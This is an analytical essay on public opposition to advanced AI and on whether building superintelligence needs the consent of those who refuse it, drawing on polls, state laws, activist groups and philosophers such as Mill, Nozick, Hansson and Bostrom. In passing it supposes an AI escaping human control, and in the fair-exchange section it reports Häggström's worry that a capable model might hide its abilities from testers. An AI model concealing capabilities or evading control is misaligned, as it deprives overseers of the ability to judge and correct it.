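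None of these laws forbids a company from building a more powerful system. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company the law covers. Public reports and audits may influence companies more than fines, because customers, courts and investors can use the information in them.

Even these laws have powerful opponents. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry super PACs want to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

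Most voters preferred safety standards to a ban when the AI Policy Institute offered them both, and these states adopted roughly such standards. The state laws therefore don't prove that politicians ignored the public. Voters could still complain that the laws are too weak, because the standards in that poll included protection against AI evading human control.

### Organised opposition

The groups that want AI stopped are small, and the large organisations that criticise AI mostly want something else.

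PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Its protests have been small. Business Insider counted about 60 people at one outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. Stop AI, a group in the San Francisco area, demands a permanent ban and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

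ControlAI, a British non-profit, focuses on lawmakers. By December 2025, more than 100 UK parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, according to The Guardian. ControlAI also wants to prohibit superintelligence, but a politician can support binding rules without supporting a ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has the longest list of signatories, but signing takes less commitment than attending a protest.

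The QuitGPT boycott of ChatGPT is hard to measure from outside. Only OpenAI knows how many customers have left, and few of them will have told the company why.

Trade unions have far more members. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, represents nearly 15 million workers. But unions usually bargain over how employers use AI. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars studios from counting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees. The contract protects jobs but does not stop AI companies from building better models.

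Local campaigns against data centres have achieved the most. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks them, counted at least 142 groups in 24 states by March 2025 and estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects in under a year.

A few politicians are trying to unite opponents of data centres with opponents of superintelligence. William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, won a Democratic nomination for the House in Michigan partly by appealing to fears about data centres, according to Common Dreams. He called for a pause on both data-centre construction and AI model development. Such an alliance could give opponents of superintelligence many more supporters, but it might break up once a company offered to pay for its own electricity.

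### Calls for pacing from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the call.

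Amodei gave details in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

These calls differ from each other and from demands for a ban. The letter asks for the means to slow AI. Someone can sign it without wanting to use those means yet, so signing does not make a person an opponent. Amodei's plan would make every leading company wait, so it is a mild form of opposition as defined here. But its purpose is to let companies finish building very powerful AI more safely, whereas PauseAI would forbid them to continue until they met a condition, and Stop AI would forbid it forever.

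Two employees, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, went further and endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, which includes a permanent ban. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has stayed in his job even though he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at above 10%. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of racing towards superintelligence.

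David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because leading companies can afford audits that might ruin a new competitor. But a compulsory wait between models would also delay the leaders, and the accusation does not apply to the employees who support a ban that could end their own jobs.

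Industry support could matter politically even if companies have mixed motives, because legislators find it easier to pass a law when the companies it covers are asking for one. But legislators may also go no further than the version those companies prefer.

### Does majority opinion shape policy?

The best-known research on this question suggests that ordinary Americans have little influence. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. For each proposal, they did the following:

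1. They estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population.
2. They scored the positions of major interest groups.
3. They checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

Taken alone, the middle group's opinion predicted what the government did, but its effect fell almost to zero once Gilens and Page accounted for the rich and for interest groups. By contrast, the government adopted about 45% of the changes that four in five rich people supported and 18% of those that only one in five supported.

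Critics dispute how often this matters. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) examined the same data and found that majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) argued that the original method tends to underestimate the influence of the middle, because the two groups' opinions are so similar that their effects are hard to separate statistically.

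Gilens and Page can reply that people who get what they want only when the rich agree with them are lucky rather than powerful. This distinction would matter if rich Americans came to support AI much more than everyone else does. Opposition to AI varies little with education, which suggests that rich and poor don't yet differ much, though education is only a rough guide to wealth.

They also found that American government resists change, whoever has influence, which is more discouraging for opponents of AI. Proposals with a narrow majority in favour succeeded about 30% of the time, and those with 80% support about 43% of the time. If a ban were a typical proposal, the 68% who supported the Sanders and Casar bill would have a little more than a one-in-three chance of getting it within four years. The true chance is probably lower, because few of those proposals threatened such a large industry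 or faced a president so opposed to them.

State governments are not much more responsive. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared public opinion with law on 39 policies and found that the two matched only about half the time, though more often on salient issues. Opponents of AI therefore have a reason to make people care more about the issue, as well as to persuade more people to agree with them.

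### When other countries disagree

An American ban would not bind developers in China or other countries. If foreign laboratories were nine months behind, a complete US halt would delay the most powerful systems by about nine months, or somewhat longer if those laboratories had relied on copying American work. After that, countries that had not agreed to stop would have the world's most advanced AI. This is the main practical argument against acting alone, and it is Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown.

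Many people in those countries like AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites a 2024 Ipsos survey in which 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The online samples in some of these countries overrepresent educated city dwellers, but the gap is so large that this probably does not explain all of it. If Americans persuaded other governments to accept a ban, they might override majorities elsewhere.

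Supporters of a treaty can answer that Ipsos asked about products and services, not superintelligence. Someone can value a translation app and still not want anyone to build a machine that nobody can control. People who like AI might therefore accept a treaty that left existing tools alone. Until pollsters ask the same question about superintelligence in many countries, neither side can claim to speak for most of humanity.

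Supporters also argue that a treaty needs far fewer participants than a world vote. Only a few countries have companies that can build the most advanced systems, and the United States and China matter most. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that on the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. AI safety was also on the agenda for talks that week between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

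Sanders compares a possible agreement to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan distrusted the Soviet Union, so countries can agree to a treaty without trusting each other if each side can check what the other does. Inspectors could count missiles, and supporters of an AI treaty hope to count advanced chips and the large data centres that house them. Counting these would become less useful if developers learned to train dangerous systems with far fewer chips.

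Sanders's example also shows how slowly a majority can work. In 1982, about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states that held a referendum on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour the next year. Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in 1984. He and Gorbachev signed their treaty in 1987, and historians still disagree about how much the protests contributed to it. The treaty eliminated a class of missiles but did not freeze the arsenals, and it lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

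## Do the builders of AI need the consent of those who refuse it?

No government has stopped the most ambitious AI projects, so people who object to them share the danger with everyone else. Exposing objectors to that danger may wrong them even where it is legal. Requiring every objector's consent would be too much, because a single person could then block any AI project. But AI companies have so far done less than the alternatives to individual consent would require.

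### The argument from consent

**Risk imposition** means exposing other people to a chance of harm they did not choose. The argument that building transformative AI is wrong for this reason runs as follows:

1. Building transformative AI exposes everyone to serious risk.
2. It is wrong to expose people to serious risk without their consent.
3. Most people have not consented.
4. Therefore, building transformative AI is wrong.

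The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares developing advanced AI to a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. If each of them has 40 years left to live, the jump would shorten each life by an average of 0.4 years, or about 146 days, to save five minutes.

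Häggström likens the driver to Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5. He notes three differences: nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, far more is at stake on both sides, and the driver at least asks. He thinks all three oblige Altman to be more careful than the driver. It is doubtful that the higher stakes do, because a powerful AI system could offer its users much more than five minutes, which makes the choice harder than the taxi example suggests.

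A closer precedent is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied this and thought it very unlikely, but still called further work "highly desirable". Nobody consulted the rest of humanity before the test. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know it then. The good outcome doesn't settle whether they were right to take the chance, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong.

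### Is the risk serious?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is among those who think the danger is fairly small. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), written while he was working on safety at OpenAI, he put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He thought AI might remain a set of tools, as unable to plot against people as a search engine is. He also doubted the assumption, common in predictions of catastrophe, that a highly intelligent system would single-mindedly pursue a senseless goal. He thought AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in its extinction.

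But 2% is twice the risk the taxi driver proposed, and it applies to everyone alive. Someone who agrees with Aaronson should accept that the risk is serious, even if they think it worth taking. To deny that, they would have to put the risk far lower. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He does not rest his case on this figure, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. It could rule out crossing a street, for example, because that has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a world war.

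Confidence that AI is safe may not be enough either. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the Swedish philosopher Hansson (2004) imagines someone who has checked a revolver and says they know it is empty. If somebody then points it at their head and asks to pull the trigger, they can reasonably refuse, because higher stakes call for greater certainty. Hansson adds that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk.

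Suppose an engineer believes superintelligence would be harmless, but allows a 5% chance that colleagues who put the risk of extinction at 20% are right. Her estimate of the risk should be at least 1% (0.05 × 0.20), the same as in the taxi. This reasoning could make anyone who predicts catastrophe seem worth heeding, so it matters who the pessimists are. Here they include people who build the technology. According to Häggström, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the risk at between 10% and 25%.

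The premise also covers harms short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, found that vulnerability to AI's risks was spread across users, other affected people and nearly every sector of the economy. But the argument from consent is strongest where the danger is death or the loss of human control, and weaker for some other harms. A baker does not need a rival's permission to sell cheaper bread, and a company that replaces translators with software could say it is doing the same kind of thing.

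### Two per cent, thirty-five times

How much risk a person would accept may depend on what they expect to gain. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The name comes from the scholar in German legend who sold his soul for knowledge. Aaronson said his own parameter might be as high as 2%. Some readers confused this figure with the 2% in his later essay, which was his estimate of the actual risk.

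Häggström warns against applying such a figure to one AI model at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for GPT-6 and for every other company's new models. If each release independently carries a 2% risk, the chance that at least one of *n* releases causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^*n*. That is 18% after 10 releases and about 51% after 35, which makes human extinction more likely than survival. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700.

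The calculation assumes that the releases are independent, and they may not be. If the danger depends on a single unknown fact, such as whether a common training method produces systems that people can control, the total risk could stay much closer to 2%. Each safe release would then be some evidence that the next will be safe. But later models are more capable, so the risk of each release could rise.

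Aaronson's 2% was the risk he would accept in exchange for answers to all of humanity's greatest questions. A slightly better chatbot would not supply those answers, so the figure does not apply to each release. But the calculation matters for consent even if nobody applied it that way, because someone who agrees to one gamble has not agreed to 34 more.

A Faust parameter also varies from person to person. Aaronson may accept a 2% risk out of curiosity, while Ruth, the 81-year-old who has never tried a chatbot, may not want to learn the true theory of quantum gravity and may accept no risk at all. His willingness would not give anyone permission to take that risk on her behalf.

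### Russian roulette or surgery?

Stuart Russell said in February 2026 that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison because people who play Russian roulette would be safe if they put the gun down, whereas everyone alive is going to die anyway, and about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation.

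In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. If the probability of disaster is *x*, building superintelligence now gives a higher life expectancy than never building it when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

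The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to 33% (1 − 40/60). Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. When he assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, a delay of usually no more than a few years often becomes worthwhile.

His comparison addresses the complaint that the taxi driver offers only five minutes. Suppose the passengers are all gravely ill and the only hospital is across the bridge. Jumping the gap might be a reasonable gamble, but the driver should still ask them first. Surgeons also have to ask, however good the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes medical consent as giving a single non-expert "veto power" over some interventions, even against many expert physicians. If building superintelligence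 is like surgery, people who don't want the operation seem entitled to refuse it.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström similarly objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. An advocate of Bostrom's calculation could answer that these people misjudge their own interests. But doctors may not operate on competent adults who refuse surgery just because they think the refusal is a mistake.

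The comparison with surgery fails in one respect, though. Nobody can build superintelligence for Bostrom without also exposing Ruth to it, whereas a surgeon can operate on one patient and leave the next alone.

### A veto for everyone

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether it violates someone's rights to impose even a slight risk of a harm that would violate them. Hansson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk that a simple yes would make ordinary life impossible, because almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident will die. If each resident could refuse, people would block one another's plans and create "a society of stalemates".

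The premise about consent avoids part of this problem because it applies only to serious risks, but it is hard to say where serious risks begin. Nozick pointed out that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a harm that is certain can violate rights however small it is, it is not obvious why a harm that is uncertain should need a minimum probability to do so. Klaus Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, accepts that an unqualified right against risk would drastically restrict freedom, but denies that this makes imposing risks generally acceptable.

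Häggström describes one of Hansson's objections to requiring informed consent for large projects. If every affected person has a veto, almost no project that affects many people can go ahead. If not everyone has a veto, some people will face a risk they haven't agreed to and can't opt out of, so it is misleading to call the arrangement informed consent. A taxi driver can ask each of three passengers, but among eight billion people somebody will always say no, and many others, including young children, can't give an informed answer.

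Häggström concedes that informed consent in the medical sense does not suit projects to build superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead!*, he writes that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a blanket ban, which even he finds excessive.

The objection defeats a universal right of veto, but it doesn't give builders a general licence. The reason a driver need not ask the whole town is that the danger is small and the residents get something in return, often the freedom to drive themselves. A 1% chance of killing everyone is very different. It would be possible to dispense with individual consent for roads, dams and power stations and still require something close to it for a gamble with every human life. The difficulty is that even then one stubborn person could overrule everyone else, including people who are dying of diseases that AI might cure. (What a ban would cost those who want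 AI is a question in its own right.)

### Have people consented already?

Using an AI product does not mean consenting to whatever its maker does next. Builders therefore can't establish public consent by replying that more than a billion people already use AI, most of them by choice. Marta, the translator who relies on a chatbot but would outlaw superintelligence, has agreed to terms of service that cover her account but not a risk of extinction. Daniel, the illustrator who refuses image generators, has not agreed even to such terms.

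Consent to something also means little if people cannot avoid it. In King's College London's June 2026 survey of British adults, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI, even if they wanted to.

Another possible reply is that citizens consent through the governments they elect, which have allowed AI companies to operate. Häggström thinks such consent would require elections in which the danger of AI was a central campaign issue and voters were well informed about it. The American elections of November 2026 did not come close, because most voters cared more about other issues.

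Aaronson questions whether inventors have ever needed permission, pointing out that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electricity, cars or the internet, despite the upheavals they caused. This suggests that a lack of consent is not enough to condemn a technology. But it does not show that people have consented to AI, and the makers of those earlier inventions did not think their work had a substantial chance of killing everyone.

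It is therefore hard to deny that most people have not consented, though most have not refused either, because nobody has asked them. The weakest premise is that the builders need consent, which is false if it gives everyone a veto. Philosophers have proposed several less demanding requirements instead.

### A vote

Häggström proposes that "a solid majority of the world's population" should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This would end the stalemate, since no single person could block the project. It would also be far stricter than any requirement AI companies now face.

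A majority's agreement is not consent from the people it outvotes. If 60% of eight billion people voted in favour, 3.2 billion would still face the risk without having agreed to it. Democracies often impose risks on outvoted minorities, for example by building nuclear plants or going to war. With superintelligence, the majority would at least be risking their own lives too, which gives them a reason to be careful.

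But the bet would be better for some people than for others, depending on how many years they have left. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life if it went well. By Bostrom's reasoning, someone with 10 years left gains on average if the risk of disaster is below 67% (1 − 10/30), while someone with 60 years left gains only if it is below 25% (1 − 60/80). At a risk of 40%, older voters could vote in their own interest for a project that was against the interests of the young, including children, who have the most years to lose and would have no vote.

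The question on the ballot would matter too. Voters asked to approve one release at a time might accept a 2% risk 35 times without ever agreeing to the combined risk of 51%. To consent to that total, they would have to vote on a whole programme of development with a limit on its overall risk, but nobody can yet measure that risk reliably.

No institution could hold a world vote on AI today. A national referendum would be easier to hold, but the citizens of one country cannot consent for the rest. A world vote also might not go the way opponents in rich countries expect, because people in Asia are much more enthusiastic about AI.

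### What people would agree to

Some philosophers ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, instead of what they have agreed to. In the best-known version, people choose the rules of their society before they know what place they will have in it. Each of them could turn out to be Ruth or a laboratory's chief executive.

John Harsanyi thought people in this position would choose whatever gave them the best result on average. If they cared only about how long they would live and accepted Bostrom's figures, they would agree to a 96% risk of extinction. Many people would take that as evidence against Harsanyi's method. John Rawls thought people in this position would try to make the worst position in society as good as possible. His rule gives no clear answer about superintelligence, because a disaster would kill everyone, but without superintelligence some children will still die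 of cancer, and for them the result is about as bad.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that such thought experiments help with real risks at all, because not knowing one's place in society is different from not knowing whether a technology is safe. A simpler objection is that the refuser has actually said no, and telling her that a better-informed version of herself would have said yes still overrules her.

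### Payment

Builders could also pay people for the risks they impose on them. This works fairly well for some harms. A company that puts a translator out of work could help pay for her retraining or pension, and governments could tax AI profits to provide everyone with an income. But nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction afterwards, so payment for that risk would have to come beforehand.

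Compensating everyone for the risk would be very expensive. American regulators typically value preventing one death at $10 million or more. At $10 million, a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion for eight billion people, about seven times what the world produces in a year. Regulators in poorer countries use much lower values, but even at $1 million per death the total would be $80 trillion. If superintelligence proved as productive as its supporters hope, its owners might eventually be able to pay this, but only after taking the risk.

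Paying people is also different from getting their consent. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window and leaves money for a new one has still broken it without permission. Some people who refuse AI would agree to it for a price, but others object on religious or moral grounds and would not accept any amount.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own solution starts with a right not to be exposed to risk, which other considerations can override. He suggests that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable when society distributes risks fairly and the person benefits from the system as a whole. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but they all benefit from being able to travel. Hansson extends the idea to exchanges of different kinds of risks and benefits, so someone who never drives may still benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

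People who refuse AI do not impose a similar risk on AI companies, so any exchange would have to be of this wider kind. Daniel might accept some risk from AI in return for better medicines, even if he never uses a chatbot. This may well be a fair exchange if the AI system helps to design drugs and could not escape control, and in that case the company would not need his permission.

To judge whether an arrangement is fair, it helps to separate the people who face a risk, those who benefit and those who decide. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes sorting everyone concerned into these three roles, which can overlap, and looking for combinations that are ethically troubling. Applied to superintelligence, the method might give the following result:

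| Person | Exposed to the risk? | Benefits if it goes well? | Decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a leading AI company | Yes | Yes, enormously | Yes |
| Marta, who uses AI every day | Yes | Probably | Only as a voter |
| Daniel, who refuses to use it | Yes | Perhaps, through medicine | Only as a voter |
| Farmer in a country with no AI companies | Yes | Unclear | No |

The farmer has the strongest complaint, because he bears the same risk as the company's head but has no say and no promised benefit. The taxi passengers are much better off, because although they face the danger, they would save the five minutes and can decide.

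Other industries also endanger people who have no say in them. People who live near an airport never agreed to the risk of a plane crashing into their homes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, mandatory standards, enforcement, legal liability and a low public tolerance for risk make up for the gap between the people who are vulnerable and the people responsible. For AI, comparable safeguards are new or missing.

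A fair exchange is probably the most promising substitute for individual consent, because it explains why drivers may put others at some risk without asking them, but doesn't justify every risk. AI companies would have to keep the risk low, let independent bodies check it, pay for the damage they do and share the gains with people who never chose AI. Häggström similarly wants developers to show that the risk is small before release. He thinks their current tests can't show this, because testers can't try every situation and a capable model might hide its abilities.

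The requirement does not settle who judges whether the system works to a person's advantage. If Bostrom's figures were right, taking even a large risk could be to a refuser's advantage, at least in years of life. She might reply that a longer life among machines she considers immoral is no advantage to her. A regulator could overrule her more easily on probabilities than on what makes her life worth living.

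### Could refusers live apart?

If the taxi driver let unwilling passengers out before the jump, they would have no complaint. Refusers might likewise live without AI and leave it to those who want it, as the Old Order Amish do with many technologies. Most Old Order churches forbid members to own cars but let them ride in other people's. Members also trade with outsiders, so living apart does not require complete isolation.

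American law exempts the Amish from some general requirements. Congress exempted self-employed Amish from the national pension system in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Governments could make similar exceptions for people who refuse AI, for example by allowing schools without AI or letting people file their taxes on paper. Those who refuse AI might also sell to customers who prefer human work, much as Amish carpenters sell furniture to people who aren't Amish.

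But opting out of using cars hasn't freed the Amish from the consequences of cars. Their horse-drawn buggies share the roads with motor traffic, and drivers sometimes hit them. Similarly, Daniel can refuse to use an image generator, but he can't prevent his clients from using one or stop a swindler from imitating his voice. A community without computers would still depend on the surrounding country's banks, hospitals and power grid, and would be no safer than anyone else if a superintelligent system escaped human control.

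Living apart is therefore a good answer for people who object to using AI themselves, but it does little for those who fear what AI will do to the world, because those effects would reach them wherever they lived.

### The right to a human alternative

Even opting out of using AI requires knowing when it is in use. The public radio station KUNR (2025) reported that Utah requires state-regulated businesses to disclose when they use AI with customers, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a customer asks. California passed a law on chatbot disclosure in 2019 and extended its disclosure rules to police departments in 2025. These laws require disclosure but do not by themselves entitle people to deal with a human instead.

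New York's proposed Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights (A 3265) would go further. According to the law firm Steptoe's March 2026 *State AI Legislative Tracker*, it would let residents opt out of an automated system and work with a human instead. It would also entitle them to know when such a system is in use, and how and why it contributed to a decision about them. Legislators had introduced the bill but not passed it by then.

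Kate Devlin, who helped lead the British survey, argues that consent is meaningful only if people can choose when AI is applied, how it interacts with them and how to opt out "where it matters". People could disagree about where it matters, but a human alternative is probably more important for a benefits claim or a medical diagnosis than for film recommendations.

The right would also be worth little if the human service were much slower or more expensive. A bank could comply by keeping one clerk for a whole city. Charging only the refusers for the extra staff would make them pay to refuse, while spreading the cost would make everyone else pay for a service they don't want.

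Dealing with a person would not guarantee avoiding AI either, since the clerk may ask a chatbot what to do. The New York bill covers systems that make decisions "without human intervention", so it might well be satisfied if a clerk read the machine's advice and then signed the form. A stricter law could require the whole decision to be free of AI, but as AI improves, that might leave refusers with worse diagnoses than other patients. Adults already have the right to refuse treatment that would help them, but parents who refused AI for a sick child would find their refusal harder to justify.

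## May a majority forbid AI to people who want to build or use it?

A majority may stop people from endangering others, but it has no right to stop them from using AI just because it dislikes AI. By that standard, a ban on most uses of today's AI would be unjust, while a ban on superintelligence might not be. Whether a ban on superintelligence is just also depends on how much a delay would harm the sick and the poor, how long the ban would last, and how much force governments would need to enforce it.

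### Dislike and danger

The usual starting point is the **harm principle**, the rule that people may be coerced only to prevent harm to others. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill applied it to democracies as well as to kings. He feared a "tyranny of the majority", in which most people force their customs on everyone else by law or social pressure. Under this principle, a person's own good is not a sufficient reason for coercion, so nobody may take away someone's chatbot just because it is making them lazy.

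Offence does not count as harm. Mill imagined a country whose Muslim majority banned pork because they found it disgusting. He accepted that the disgust would be sincere, but thought the public had no business interfering with personal tastes. By the same reasoning, Daniel may refuse to use image generators, criticise people who do and urge customers to boycott them, but people who share his disgust may not outlaw the generators because of it. They also may not ban superintelligent machines just because they agree with Johnnie Moore, the evangelical leader, that such machines are immoral.

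Losing work to a competitor isn't the kind of harm Mill had in mind either. Anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from other people's disappointment, and he thought society should step in only against fraud, treachery or force. He also regarded trade as a social act that governments are entitled to regulate, so they may still protect translators' jobs if the law works, as with any other economic policy. But in his view a law that makes a product unobtainable infringes the liberty of its buyers, so a ban on chatbots would wrong Marta, though not the company that sells them.

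Mill held that liberty no longer protects conduct that carries "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public. The state may then ban the conduct, but it doesn't have to. Mill thought the state should forbid poison if people used it only for murder. Because many people need it for useful purposes, he preferred warning labels and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name, the quantity and the purpose. He also warned that governments easily abuse the power to prevent crimes, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier.

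### A laptop, a hospital and a laboratory

Suppose Marta runs a small AI model on her own computer to translate contracts. She affects only rival translators, who have no right to be spared competition, and clients, who can go elsewhere. If she used the model for fraud, the state could punish the fraud. Supporters of a ban would need evidence that small models gave many people the means to do something terrible, such as making a deadly virus. Even then, the example of poison suggests trying narrower measures first, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

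AI can make mistakes when it reads scans, and so can doctors. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 without it, with hardly any more false alarms. If that result held elsewhere, a ban would leave 14 cancers undetected for every 10,000 women screened, although some of these would never have caused harm. The state may demand evidence of safety, as it does for drugs, and patients may refuse to have AI read their scans, but a majority that dislikes machines in medicine may not refuse it for everyone else.

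A company that trains a superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who refuse to use AI. Few people would call a 1% chance of killing everyone a private matter. A town may stop a resident from storing explosives that have a 1% chance of destroying the street.

Mill's harm principle allows a majority to consider a ban on superintelligence, although the company could object that the risk is not "definite" because nobody has measured the chance. Mill contrasted definite risks with injuries too diffuse to hurt anyone in particular, such as the loss to society when a drinker becomes less useful. A catastrophe that killed everyone would hurt particular people, however uncertain its probability. The principle does not settle whether the danger is large enough to justify a ban, or whether safety standards would be enough instead.

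### The epileptic driver

A majority that forbids something risky may owe compensation to the people it stops. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered an epileptic who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Nobody can tell in advance which drivers will crash, so a ban meant to make other people safer stops him too, and leaves him paying for alternatives such as taxis.

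Nozick suggested that people who forbid an activity for the sake of their own security must compensate the person they stop if three conditions hold:

1. People generally do this kind of thing, and it plays an important part in their lives.
2. Losing it puts the person at a serious disadvantage.
3. It might harm others and is especially dangerous when this person does it.

People who are stopped from taking a risk aren't always owed compensation. A man who stops someone from playing Russian roulette on him owes that person nothing. Residents who stop a nearby factory from using an efficient but very dangerous process don't owe compensation either.

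Nozick also considered letting people impose harm as long as they pay for it afterwards. One of his objections is that people fear some harms even when they expect full compensation. A man who is told that someone may break his arm next month and pay him $2,000 will spend the month afraid. Such a rule would compensate the victims but not the people who were afraid and never harmed.

Applied to a ban on AI, his principle might give these results:

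| Who loses | Closest comparison | What they might be owed |
|---|---|---|
| Marta, if the ban covers her laptop | The epileptic driver | The cost of a substitute, such as an assistant |
| Hospital patients, if it covers diagnostic AI | The epileptic driver | Care that is as good, for example from extra radiologists |
| A company training a superintelligence | The dangerous factory | Nothing |
| People with diseases that superintelligence might have cured | Neither | Unclear |

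Marta's claim for compensation would be against everyone the ban made safer. The money would have to come from taxes, some of which she would pay herself. She might be owed less if every translator lost AI at once, because she would not fall behind her competitors. The patients waiting for a cure are the hardest case. They could lose more than anyone, and nobody can compensate them after they die, but the principle does not cover them because the ban does not forbid them to do anything.

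American law can require less compensation. When Kansas banned alcohol, a brewer named Peter Mugler argued that the state had in effect taken his brewery, which was worth little for any other purpose. In 1887 the Supreme Court ruled that Kansas owed him nothing. Governments sometimes pay anyway. When Australia tightened its gun laws in 1996, it bought about 650,000 firearms from their owners. Even if an AI company has no right to payment, paying it might reduce its resistance to a ban.

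The principle's weakness is that people can describe the same activity in different ways. Hardly anyone trains a superintelligence, but many people do research, and a company could say it was doing research in a more dangerous way than others. Nozick recognised this difficulty. In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Rabinowitz (1978) went further and called Nozick's whole treatment of risky acts "radically mistaken". In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, Warren (2026) argues that the larger theory the principle belongs to fails at every step. But the case for compensation doesn't need that theory. If most people gain from a ban at the expense of a few, it is only fair that they share the losses.

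### The case for the willing

In a free society, those who want to forbid something must give the reasons, so people who want to build or use AI don't have to prove that they need it. People have predicted disaster from many technologies that turned out to be harmless.

Research also has a special claim to freedom because it is close to thought and speech. Germany's constitution declares research free, and in 2000 an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A better way to train AI may be just a page of mathematics. To suppress it, the state would have to read what mathematicians write and punish some of them for it. Suppressing the idea would also prevent whatever else it might have led to, which nobody can know in advance.

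This argument is a better defense of ideas than of large projects. Mill thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and it expresses ideas only in the sense that building a bridge does.

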